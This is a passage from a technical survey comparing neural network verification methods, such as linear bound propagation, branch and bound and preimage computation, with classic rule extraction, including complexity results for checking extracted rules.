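With $\alpha_1 = \tfrac12$ the bound is −0.4, which again matches the joint LP. With $\alpha_1$ equal to 0 or 1 it is −0.9, no better than IBP. DeepPoly always uses 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines, as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*. α-CROWN, a later method, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to improve the final bound. Le and colleagues rank IBP as the fastest and loosest of the three, DeepPoly in the middle, and α-CROWN as the slowest and tightest.

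*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing one linear bound takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. The method also needs the range of every unstable unit's net input before it can draw the lines. The tightest ranges the paper describes come from treating each such unit as an output and substituting backward. This adds many passes, but they consist of matrix products, which graphics processors (GPUs) can run in large batches. α-CROWN can also use its slopes to tighten these ranges, and narrower ranges give smaller triangles. That wouldn't help with the cancelling network, where the ranges are already exact.

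Linear bounds work for curved activation functions as well as for ReLU. The bounds are tangents, which touch the curve at one point, and secants, which join two points on it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the sine function. Where the curve bends downward, the secant between the ends of the range lies below it and a tangent lies above it. Where the curve bends upward, the secant lies above it and a tangent lies below. The logistic function bends upward for negative net inputs and downward for positive ones, so the same approach works for networks like Thrun's. If the range includes 0, the upper line must stay above both parts of the curve and the lower line must stay below both.

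Because linear bounds go back to the inputs, they can also use relationships between the inputs. Le and colleagues verified a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An error in the receiver's estimate of the signal's phase rotates all the received symbols by the same angle. Le and colleagues added this rotation to the front of the network as a linear layer with only two inputs, the two coordinates of the rotation. A box around the symbols would have let each one rotate by a different angle. For their largest network, adding this layer lowered the median guaranteed limit on the reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27. Plain IBP would have lost the shared rotation right after the added layer.

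### Cutting the problem into pieces

Thrun's own remedy for rules his algorithm couldn't prove was to split the box of inputs and try again. One cut at $x = 0$ is enough for the cancelling network. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $h_2$ and $h_4$ are always 0, so the assumption $y \ge 0.5$ becomes $h_1 - h_3 \ge 0.5$. The first backward phase requires $h_1$ to be at least 0.5 and $h_3$ to be at most 0.5. Both equal $x$, so $x$ must be 0.5. In the second sweep, both activations are 0.5 and the output is 0, which contradicts the assumption. The other half works the same way with $h_2$ and $h_4$. IBP can also prove the rule by splitting, but its upper bound on $y$ is the width of the piece, so it needs five equal pieces instead of two.

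The cut at 0 works because all four ReLU units switch between off and on there, so each unit is stable in both halves. Linear bounds are then exact, and a single pass on each half gives an output of 0. If the cut were at 0.5, the sweeps would still be stuck on the piece from −1 to 0.5.

When modern verifiers apply branch and bound to ReLU networks, they usually split at these switching points rather than cutting the range of an input. They pick an unstable unit and consider two cases, one where the net input $z$ is at least 0 and $h = z$, and one where $z$ is negative and $h = 0$. The unit needs no triangle in either case, so the bounds usually get tighter.

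Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, starting with only the original problem. It takes a case from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin by which the property holds. If the bound is positive, the case is proved. Otherwise, the verifier uses a rule of thumb to pick another ReLU unit, splits the case on that unit's state, and adds the two new cases to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property is true. Once a case fixes the state of every unit, the network is linear for the inputs in that case, and an LP can compute the bound exactly. If that bound is negative, the case contains a real counterexample.

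The condition that defines a case also restricts the inputs. In the cancelling network, $h_1$ is on only when $x \ge 0$. If the verifier uses this to recompute the ranges of the other three units, all three units become stable and the output is exactly 0. If it keeps the old triangles, the upper bound falls only from 1 to 0.5, which just fails to prove the rule, so the verifier has to split another unit. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier of this type, uses a method called β-CROWN to include these conditions in its linear bounds. The method gives each condition a non-negative multiplier, much like the multipliers that certify an LP bound.

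At worst, the number of cases doubles with every unstable unit, but in practice tight bounds let the verifier prove many cases early. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases for five image classifiers. They also noticed that the bound rarely gets worse when a case is split. With the triangle relaxation it never does, because the new constraints only remove possibilities. α,β-CROWN doesn't guarantee this, since it searches for new slopes in every case, but for four of the five classifiers the bound never got worse along at least 97% of the paths through the trees. Ren and colleagues therefore had the verifier split several units at once and backtrack if it had made more splits than necessary. This reduced the average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

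Branch and bound, like Thrun's search from general to specific rules, splits whatever it can't prove, but it can split on the states of ReLU units instead of halving ranges of inputs. On the toy robot arm's network, Thrun's search never ends, because halving never cuts exactly at the edges of the unsafe range. The network's three ReLU units switch on at 40.2, 40.5 and 40.8 degrees, so fixing their states leaves only four ranges of angles, and the height is a linear function of the angle in each. A verifier can therefore compute the exact minimum height, −1 at 40.5 degrees, which refutes the rule that every angle is safe. It could also find the exact edges of the unsafe range by solving two linear equations.

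This guarantee depends on each unit being linear on either side of a bend. A logistic unit isn't linear over any interval, so splitting its range tightens the bounds but never makes them exact. α,β-CROWN extends branch and bound to such functions, but a proof for Thrun's networks would still need some margin between the true output and the threshold.

Modern verifiers also split inputs when there are only a few of them. Li and colleagues recommend splitting the input with the largest $|a_i|(u_i - l_i)$, where $a_i$ is its coefficient in the linear bound and $u_i - l_i$ is the width of its interval. This input contributes most to the spread of the bound, and splitting it often works better than splitting the longest side of the box. A GPU can process tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once. An image has thousands of inputs, so splitting one pixel's range at a time makes little progress,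 and splitting ReLU units is usually better. The verifier PyRAT, for example, splits inputs for small networks and ReLU units for larger ones.

The table compares the methods. The joint LP and the linear bounds are each computed once from the initial ranges, without the repeated updates described above.

| | IBP | Validity interval analysis | Joint LP | Linear bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
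| Direction | Forward | Forward and backward, repeatedly | All layers at once | Backward from the output to the inputs | Set by the bounding method it uses |
| Kept between units | Intervals | Intervals between layers, linear constraints within a layer | Linear constraints across the whole network | Linear functions of earlier units | The same as its bounding method, plus fixed ReLU states |
| Cost | About two runs of the network | Two small LPs per unit for each weight layer it belongs to, in every sweep | One large LP per bound | About one gradient computation per bound | Up to $2^K$ cases for $K$ unstable units |
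| Complete | No | No | No | No | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Difference network, $x$ from 0 to 1: is $y > 0$? | Undecided (bound −0.9) | Proved in sweep 6 | Proved (bound 0.1) | Proved (bound 0.1) | Proved without a split |
| Difference network, $x$ from −1 to 1: is $y > 0$? | Undecided (bound −0.9) | Proved in sweep 6 | Undecided (bound −0.4) | Undecided (bound −0.4 at best) | Proved with one split |
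| Cancelling network: is $y < 0.5$? | Undecided (bound 2) | Undecided | Undecided (bound 1) | Undecided (bound 1 at best) | Proved with one split |

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The strongest verifiers at the 2026 competition combined linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or about 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

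Verifiers now solve more problems on small networks, and solve them faster, as the ACAS Xu problems show. Each network has five inputs, like Thrun's robot-arm network, but 300 hidden ReLU units instead of five logistic ones. When researchers first tried to verify properties of these networks, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

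The same problems also give a rough idea of how much splitting adds. Of the 186 properties, 139 are true. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54 of these. Agate, an early prototype that used plain IBP but split the inputs, proved 85. So with five inputs, splitting with the loosest bounds did better than tighter bounds without splitting. Agate ran on a GPU and SuperSimple didn't, but this probably explains little of the gap, since a few passes without splitting take very little time. Agate's approach was less useful on harder networks, and it proved none of the properties for a set of image classifiers trained for certified robustness.

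The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 problems in a set that used image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but those networks have only five inputs, each confined to a small range. In a second set, which used image classifiers with at most 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 varying inputs, it solved 160 of 200. The second set excludes images that CROWN could verify by itself, so the success rate on ordinary test images would be higher.

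The number of unstable units and how much they affect the output seem to matter more. One group of competition problems uses a tool called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable units, making the same property harder to prove.

Some networks remain difficult even after training that is meant to make them easy to verify. Kaulen contributed six image classifiers with state-of-the-art certified training to the competition. Before it began, α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on about 5% of them overall and on 14% for the worst network. The competition used 60 of these problems and deliberately overrepresented hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, and no other tool solved more than 33.

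Verification of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, is still at a very early stage. The two image-classifying transformers in the competition had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. In the competition's language problems, verifiers check only a small classifier with 128 hidden units, not a transformer. Its input is a list of 30 numbers, which the designers condensed from the longer list a language model produces for each sentence. The verifier must determine whether the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings. A proof covers the classifier on that box but not the language model, which might place another rewording outside it.

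Adversarially trained image classifiers, such as the teacher networks De Palma used, are also still mostly too hard for modern verifiers, despite steady progress in linear relaxations, splitting strategies and GPU use.

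## Working backward from outputs to inputs

Every method compared so far starts with a finished rule and tries to determine whether it holds. People looking for rules instead want to know which inputs produce a given kind of output. The set of all those inputs is called the preimage of the output set. For the robot arm, the preimage of "height below zero" is the set of all unsafe joint configurations. IBP can't search for a preimage, but Thrun's algorithm can, because the box it ends with contains the whole preimage.

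### Outer and inner sets

Exact preimages are usually too complicated to compute, so most methods approximate them with either an outer set or an inner set. An outer set contains the whole preimage and usually some other inputs, so an input outside it fails the output condition, while an input inside it may or may not satisfy the condition. An inner set lies entirely within the preimage, so every input in it satisfies the condition, and an inner box can be used as a rule without further proof.

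Outer sets can also give rules, because everything outside them has the opposite output. In the toy robot arm, the search for the dip assumed a height of at most 0 and ended with the interval from 40.45 to 40.60 degrees. This one run proves two rules, that every angle below 40.45 is safe and that every angle above 40.60 is safe. With $d$ inputs, an outer box around the unsafe region gives up to $2d$ rules with one condition each, since an input beyond any side of the box is outside it. These rules are useful only if the unsafe inputs lie close together, because the smallest box around scattered inputs may be the whole input space.

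### A preimage in four pieces

A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 shows how quickly this goes wrong. It has four hidden ReLU units and adds up their activations:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) = |x_1| + |x_2|.$$

Let the output condition be $y \ge 1.5$. The inputs that satisfy it form four triangles, one in each corner of the square, that together cover an eighth of its area. The smallest box that contains all four triangles is the whole square, so a single outer box does not exclude any inputs.

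We can find the exact preimage by going back through the network one layer at a time. The output layer turns the condition into one linear inequality, $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4 \ge 1.5$. Each of the four ReLU units can be on or off, which gives 16 cases. Each case is a polyhedron, a region defined by linear inequalities. The first weight layer turns these inequalities into conditions on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 12 of the cases are empty. For instance, the first two units can't both be on, because $x_1$ and $-x_1$ can't both be positive. The other four cases are the triangles.

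The same construction with ten inputs, 20 hidden units and the condition $y \ge 9.5$ has more than a million cases, of which 1,024 are not empty. These 1,024 regions don't touch, so no algorithm could merge them into fewer convex regions. Together they fill about one part in 3.7 billion of the input space, but the smallest box containing them all is the whole space.

With two inputs, splitting solves most of the problem. If both inputs are positive, the condition is $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$, which holds on a triangle. The smallest box containing the triangle runs from 0.5 to 1 in both inputs and has twice its area. The largest box inside the triangle runs from 0.75 to 1 in both inputs and has half its area. This inner box gives the rule "if both inputs are at least 0.75, then $y$ is at least 1.5".

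### Maire's polyhedra

*Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* (Maire, 1999) describes inversion as the core problem of rule extraction. Maire's method sends unions of polyhedra backward through the network, much as in the example. Polyhedra can have slanted sides, so they avoid the main weakness of boxes. The logistic function is curved, so Maire replaced it with a piecewise linear approximation. Adding pieces makes the approximation more accurate, so he could make the rules agree with the network as closely as he wanted.

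This precision can require a lot of computation. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) gives a worst case on the order of $b^{kn}$ polyhedra for $k$ layers of $n$ units, where $b$ is the number of straight pieces in each transfer function. Two layers of five units with ten pieces each could produce ten billion polyhedra. The resulting rules also describe the approximate network, so unlike Thrun's rules, they are not proofs about the original network unless the approximation errs only on the safe side. The paper suggests this kind of approximation as a future extension.

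ReLU networks need no approximation, since ReLU already consists of two straight pieces. Maire's method did not cover ReLU, and Forets and Schilling filled this small gap. They name rule extraction as an earlier form of their problem and observe that recent researchers who compute preimages for control systems seem unaware of Maire's and Thrun's work.

A preimage can reveal errors that testing a network on its training range can't. In one example, Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute $x^2/20$ for inputs between −20 and 20, where the function never exceeds 20. They then computed the exact set of inputs for which the network's output is between 100 and 105. This set consists of two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. For the true function, the intervals are from −45.83 to −44.72 and from 44.72 to 45.83. The network therefore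 extrapolates badly and has lost the function's symmetry. Forets and Schilling also proved that the network never outputs a negative number, by showing that the preimage of $y \le 0$ is empty.

### Inversion with intervals

Boxes are coarser than polyhedra but much faster to compute with. When Forets and Schilling used boxes instead of polyhedra to invert the transfer functions of a small two-input network, the calculation ran about 100 times faster but gave a visibly looser outer set.

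Forets and Schilling also repeated an experiment of Thrun's on a network with two inputs, two hidden logistic units and one output. The network approximates exclusive or, so its output should be high only when exactly one input is high. In one run, they restricted the first input and required an output of at least 0.5. The sweeps showed that the second input must be at most 0.41 and the output at most 0.86, whereas forward propagation alone gave an upper bound of 0.94 on the output. The paper gives the first input's range as 0 to 2, which must be a mistake. That range would allow a first input of 0 and a second input of 1, for which the network outputs about 0.78, so the second input could be well above 0.41. Their numbers fit a first input between 0.8 and 1.

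Palade, Neagu and Puscasu (2000) used interval inversion to find rules directly. In *Rule extraction from neural networks by interval propagation*, they combined interval propagation with a procedure for inverting ordinary trained networks, and tested the method on a control problem.

Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003), in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, used gradient descent for the search. They start from a single point and find its class. The target interval is 0.5 to 1 for that class's output unit and 0 to 0.5 for every other output unit. With the weights fixed, gradient descent moves the ends of the input intervals to bring the output intervals from IBP closer to their targets. It moves all the sides of the box together, whereas Thrun's search tests one enlargement at a time. The point usually grows into a box that touches the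 edge of the class. If the final output intervals lie inside the targets, IBP has proved the rule.

Their abstract reports that one rule covered 86% of a network's output and that 64 rules covered all of it in other cases. These are the best results from sets of ten networks. The detailed results give 87.57% and 89.27% for the two networks with a single rule, but the averages for the same two data sets and settings were about 13,000 and 19,000 rules. Since each rule names one class, a network whose single rule covers 87% of its inputs puts at least 87% of them in the same class. The short descriptions may therefore reflect unusually simple networks rather than a strong method. On the first MONK's problem, the finer of two settings produced an average of 47,211 rules that covered 81% of the space, although the problem has only 432 possible inputs and four rules describe its class.

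The number of starting points also limits the method. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues place them on a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With six points along each axis, six inputs (the most in any of their data sets) require 46,656 starting points, and ten inputs would require about 60 million.

*Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity* (Adam, Karras and colleagues, 2015) uses a general technique, set inversion via interval analysis, to find where a trained network can be relied on. The technique computes an output interval for a box of inputs. If every value in the interval satisfies the output condition, it adds the box to the inner set. If none does, it discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tests each half, continuing until the undecided boxes are smaller than a chosen size. This resembles Thrun's splitting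 search, but the size limit guarantees that the process ends. The inner boxes and the undecided ones together form an outer set.

### Preimages in verification

Verification researchers became interested in preimages largely because of control problems. If a network steers a vehicle, the preimage of "collision at the next step" is the set of states to avoid now.

In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) also go backward layer by layer, but they replace each layer's exact preimage with a simpler region. They sample inputs whose outputs lie outside the target and record the activations in every layer. For each layer, they then look for a simple region that contains everything leading to the target and none of the recorded activations. The region is therefore an outer set, and excluding the recorded activations keeps it from becoming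 too loose.

Their best example comes very close to what the rule extractors wanted. A network with two hidden layers balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The outer set for "left" consists of two overlapping regions, each defined by one linear inequality. In any state that satisfies neither inequality, the network provably pushes right. This rule has two conditions, each on a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Computing each outer set took less than five minutes. A controller that used the outer set for "left" in place of the network achieved a perfect score.

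The method is practical only for narrow networks. In tests with two inputs, the running time grew almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with the number of units per layer.

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, compute outer sets for much larger networks with a method called INVPROP. They choose a direction $c$ and look for a lower bound on $c \cdot x$ over all inputs in the preimage. Each bound gives a flat side of the outer set, and several directions give a polyhedron. If the output condition is $g(x) \le 0$ and $X$ is the allowed input region, every $x$ in the preimage satisfies

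$$c \cdot x \;\ge\; \min_{x' \in X}\,\bigl[\,c \cdot x' + \gamma\, g(x')\,\bigr]$$

for any multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$, by the same argument that certifies the bounds from Thrun's LPs. The minimum on the right no longer has an output condition attached, so linear bound propagation can bound it from below. INVPROP improves $\gamma$ and the slopes of the linear bounds by gradient ascent, without an LP solver.

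In the positive quarter of the four-triangle example, $g(x) = 1.5 - x_1 - x_2$. With $\gamma = 1$, the bound on $x_1$ is the minimum of $1.5 - x_2$, which is 0.5 and gives one side of the smallest outer box. The bound on $x_1 + x_2$ is 1.5, which gives the triangle's slanted side, so bounds in a few directions describe the triangle exactly.

An output condition makes the bounds on a hidden unit depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so a single pass is not enough. Thrun's algorithm repeats its sweeps for this reason. INVPROP updates the layers from last to first and repeats the process as long as the bounds improve. On one control problem, this repetition tightened the hidden-layer bounds by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the outer set by four orders of magnitude.

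Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a simple moving object with a position and a velocity. INVPROP was 2.5 times faster than earlier work, and its outer sets were more than 2,500 times tighter. For a quadrotor with six state variables, it was 3.29 times faster and the sets were 257 times tighter. The team also used INVPROP to verify robustness by adding the assumption that the network misclassifies the input. If no such input exists, the constraints can become contradictory, as in Thrun's proofs. The added assumption helped α,β-CROWN verify more properties on several benchmarks, including one with a network of 167,000 neurons.

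INVPROP gives only outer sets, while *PREMAP* (2024) can compute either kind. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes how PREMAP repeatedly splits the input region and computes linear bounds on each part. Wherever a linear lower bound on the output is above the threshold, the output is too, so those inputs form an inner set. The inputs where a linear upper bound is above the threshold form an outer set. In the four-triangle example, $y \ge x_1 + x_2$ is a valid lower bound, and the region where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$ is one of the triangles. The best linear upper bound is the constant 2, so the outer set is still the whole square. Splitting both inputs at 0 makes the bounds exact and recovers all four triangles.

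*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) finds inner and outer sets in the same run. The networks it analyzes use Bernstein polynomials as transfer functions. Each polynomial is a flexible curve defined by a list of coefficients, and it always stays between the smallest and largest of them. BernBRS alternates forward bounding with a backward step and splits the regions that remain undecided.

The backward step is very similar to Thrun's. It narrows each activation's interval by giving that activation all the slack in a constraint, as the formula for a single successor does, and it handles the constraints one at a time instead of solving an LP. Where a transfer function is monotonic, it narrows the net input's interval by bisection and keeps the endpoint that leaves the interval slightly too wide. An empty interval proves that the region contains no point of the preimage. Albool and Shoukry do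 not cite Thrun, and as with IBP, the similarity alone is not evidence of influence.

Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, in small boxes around test images. The target covered about half of each box's volume. The inner set's average share of the preimage ranged from 84.5% for a small network to 1.8% for a large one, and no run took longer than 176 seconds. A baseline that used CROWN's linear bounds and ran for a comparable time never found an inner set. They did not compare BernBRS with INVPROP or PREMAP, because the published versions of those methods are for ReLU networks. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the algorithm and how much from the special transfer functions.

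### Tightening one variable at a time

Thrun's LPs find the smallest and largest value of one variable under all the constraints in one weight layer. Optimisation researchers do the same with the constraints of the whole network, which they call optimization-based bound tightening (OBBT). They often place a trained network inside a larger optimisation problem, for instance as a fast substitute for a simulation. An exact solver represents each unstable ReLU unit with an extra variable that must be 0 or 1, and the unit's bounds appear as constants in the constraints. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) explains that tighter bounds can shorten the solver's search.

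*ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) describes a version of OBBT that solves two LPs per unit over a relaxation of the whole network, and stricter versions that still require some variables to be 0 or 1. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), keeping that requirement soon takes more computation than the tighter bounds save. The 2025 paper also notes that the tightening problems can use known bounds on the network's output. With an output bound, OBBT uses the main idea of Thrun's backward phase.

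For a network the size of Thrun's robot-arm network, OBBT solves two LPs for each of the 14 units, or 28 in total, while each of Thrun's sweeps solves 38 smaller ones. OBBT usually goes through the units from inputs to outputs. Repeating it with a bound on the output is equivalent to solving the repeated joint LPs that prove the rule about the cancelling network. But *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that solving two LPs per unit scales badly to deep and large networks.

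### Clipping the input region

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gets much of the benefit of these LPs without an LP solver. It works inside branch and bound, using linear functions of the inputs that linear bound propagation has already produced. Suppose a property requires $y > 0$ and the verifier has a lower bound $y \ge a \cdot x + c$. Any counterexample must satisfy $a \cdot x + c \le 0$, so the verifier can ignore the rest of the box. Fixing a ReLU unit on or off gives similar constraints.

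The simpler of their two algorithms, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains every point satisfying the constraint. For a single constraint, the new limit on input $i$ when $a_i > 0$ is

$$x_i \;\le\; l_i - \frac{m}{a_i}, \qquad m = \min_{l \le x \le u}\,(a \cdot x + c),$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper ends of the box. If $a_i$ is negative, the formula gives a lower limit from $u_i$ instead. This is the slack formula from Thrun's backward phase, with $-m$ as the slack. The difference is that Thrun's constraint comes from one layer of weights, while this one summarises the network all the way from the output to the inputs. A single step can therefore narrow the inputs directly.

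For the difference network with $x$ from −1 to 1, linear bounds alone can't prove that the output is positive, since the best lower bound is −0.4. But two of the possible lower bounds are $0.5x - 0.4$ and $-0.5x - 0.4$. Both must be at most 0 at any counterexample, so $x$ must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Computing new linear bounds for this range and clipping again gives −0.6 to 0.6, then −0.4 to 0.4, −0.2 to 0.2 and finally the single point 0. The output there is 0.1, which is a contradiction, so repeated clipping proves the rule without a split.

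In large networks, recomputing all the bounds after each step would take too long. Zhou and colleagues instead keep the linear functions they already have for the hidden units and evaluate them over the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation.

The second algorithm, complete clipping, bounds a hidden unit using the constraint itself instead of replacing it with a box. With one constraint, there is only one multiplier to choose, and its best value is either 0 or one of at most $n$ breakpoints, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The algorithm can find this value by sorting the breakpoints. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the commercial LP solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to produce about equally accurate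 bounds, even when limited to ten iterations. Some of this 880-fold difference is probably due to the GPU processing many small problems in parallel.

Clipping reduced the number of cases in branch and bound by as much as 96%. Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN.

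## How rule extraction and verification are related

People extract rules to understand a network and verify properties to be sure of its behaviour, but an extracted rule and a verified property are the same kind of statement. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a rule about a network $N$ as

$$\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x)).$$

Here $\varphi$ is a condition on the input and $\psi$ a condition on the output, and the implication must be true for every input $x$. Thrun's rules about the robot arm, local robustness, and the if-then properties in the verification competition all have this form. Rule extraction and verification differ in where the statement comes from and what people want to use it for.

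### Finding a rule and being given one

An extractor that guarantees its rules must prove, for each one, that no input satisfies the condition but violates the conclusion, which is a verification problem. In Thrun's extractor, proposing rules and verifying them are easy to separate, because a search generates candidate boxes and validity interval analysis tests them. α,β-CROWN could replace validity interval analysis without any change to the search. It is a stronger verifier and would prove the rule for some enlarged boxes that validity interval analysis leaves undecided, so the search could often grow a larger box from the same seed.

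An extractor whose rules are all guaranteed to be correct may still not be useful for verification. For example, one that returned only single inputs with their classes would be sound, but it couldn't be used to verify a claim about a whole box. An extractor that describes the network completely can be used this way. Suppose it returns a list of boxes, each labelled with a class, that together cover every input and always match the network's classification. To check whether all of a box $I$ belongs to class $C$, we look for a listed box that overlaps $I$ and has a different label. The rule is true if there is no such box. Otherwise, any input in the overlap is a counterexample. We can check every rule of this kind with the list, so producing and searching it must be at least as hard as verification.

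The biggest difference is where the statement comes from. Engineers write a property to express what the network should do, so a counterexample reveals a fault. An extracted rule describes what the network actually does, even when that is wrong, so someone has to compare the rule with the real robot arm to notice a fault.

Extraction also requires choosing which rules to report, whereas a verifier receives one rule and returns one of three answers. Infinitely many rules are true of the toy robot arm, since every interval of angles below 40.45 degrees gives one. The extractor has to pick a few that are general, cover most of the inputs and make sense to a reader.

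An undecided check does less harm in extraction than in verification. It earns no points in the verification competition, but in Thrun's search it only makes one rule a little narrower. Craven distinguishes growth in running time, which affects both tasks, from growth in the size of the rule set, which affects only extraction. He cites four studies, including Thrun's, as evidence that rules built only with "and" often become too numerous to understand. He also objects that none of the methods he reviewed lets a user trade accuracy for simplicity in a controlled way. Verification does not allow this trade, because a single counterexample makes a rule false.

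### How hard it is to check a rule

Wurm studies several types of rule, each more general than the one before. A propositional rule combines conditions on single variables, such as $x_1 \le 0.5$, using "and", "or" and "not". Thrun's box rules are a simple case. An oblique rule can also use weighted sums, as in $x_1 + 2x_2 \le 3$, so its regions can have slanted sides. An $m$-of-$n$ rule requires at least, at most or exactly $m$ of $n$ such conditions to hold.

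A monotonicity rule, such as "raising an input value never lowers the output", needs separate treatment because it compares the network's outputs on two inputs. Wurm converts such a rule by placing two copies of the network side by side. The combined network takes $x$ and $y$ as inputs and computes both $N(x)$ and $N(y)$. The rule then becomes "if $x \le y$, then $N(x) \le N(y)$", which is an ordinary oblique rule about the combined network.

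Validity interval analysis can test the converted rule, since it accepts linear constraints between inputs. For example, it can prove that the output of $N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with inputs from 0 to 1, never falls by 0.1 or more as the input rises. We assume the opposite, that $x \le y$ and $N(x) \ge N(y) + 0.1$. Plain forward intervals allow $N(x) = 1$ and $N(y) = 0$, because they ignore the constraint $x \le y$. Each sweep of validity interval analysis narrows the range of both inputs by 0.1 at each end, as in the difference network, and the sixth reaches a contradiction.

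Wurm proves that checking any of these types of rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, "no" means that the rule is false. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give one for every problem in co-NP, and no such method is known.

The hardness proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and two hidden units for each input:

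$$v_i = f(2x_i - 1), \qquad \bar v_i = f(1 - 2x_i).$$

The function $f$ clips its argument to the range from 0 to 1, which takes only a few ReLU units. The unit $v_i$ is positive only if $x_i$ is above one half, and $\bar v_i$ only if $x_i$ is below one half, so they stand for "true" and "false". For each clause, another unit $c_j$ applies $f$ to the sum of the three matching units. With $q$ clauses, the output is

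$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{q} c_j - (q-1)\Bigr).$$

If some choice of true and false satisfies every clause, setting the inputs to the matching ones and zeros makes every $c_j$ equal to 1, so $y = 1$. If no choice does, the output is 0 for every input. If any input is rounded to zeros and ones, at least one clause is false, and all three of that clause's units were already 0 before the rounding. The clauses therefore add up to at most $q-1$, and the final ReLU gives 0. The rule "for every input between 0 and 1, $y < 1$" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

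This rule has a single box as its condition and a single interval as its conclusion, so the difficulty remains even if only Thrun's simple rules are allowed. It also remains when the margin is wide, because the output is either 0 everywhere or reaches 1, so the rule "$y < 0.5$" is just as hard to check.

A two-variable puzzle shows how this affects validity intervals. Take the four clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$", "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", "not $x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$", which can't all be true. To prove $y < 1$, we assume $y \ge 1$, so all four clause units must equal 1. The two units in each clause must then add up to at least 1. Any one of the units $v_1$, $\bar v_1$, $v_2$ and $\bar v_2$ can still be 0 if the others are 1, so the input intervals don't shrink and the rule stays undecided.

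Splitting the range of $x_1$ at one half solves the problem. In the lower half $v_1$ is 0, so the first two clauses require both $v_2$ and $\bar v_2$ to be 1, which means $x_2$ would have to be both 1 and 0. The upper half leads to the same kind of contradiction. With $n$ variables, splitting can take up to $2^n$ pieces, and Wurm's result suggests that no method avoids such growth on every network.

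The other half of the proof shows that a false rule always has short evidence against it. Wurm's certificate records which ReLU units are on and which side of each boundary in the rule the input and output lie on. Once these are fixed, every remaining condition is linear, so a computer can quickly check whether any input satisfies them all. Branch and bound does the same check when it has fixed the state of every unit. No comparably short evidence is known for true rules in general, and a proof may have to cover a very large number of cases.

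Wurm proves the same result for networks of on-off units with true-or-false inputs, but that proof is less informative. It puts the whole puzzle into the rule's condition and pairs it with an impossible conclusion, so it works for any network but doesn't establish anything about rules with simple conditions. The theorems also don't cover logistic units like those in Thrun's networks. Wurm notes that with such units one must first specify how the network computes its function and how much computation that takes.

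When the puzzle has no solution, the rule "the output is always 0" describes the puzzle network completely. Even a rule this simple can be very hard to extract with a guarantee, because guaranteeing it means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

### Whether a set of rules can replace a network

A user who wants to understand a network needs a set of rules, but every rule in the set can be true while large parts of the network remain undescribed. Wurm asks whether a set is consistent, meaning that at least one network obeys all its rules, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that the rules never allow more than one output for the same input.

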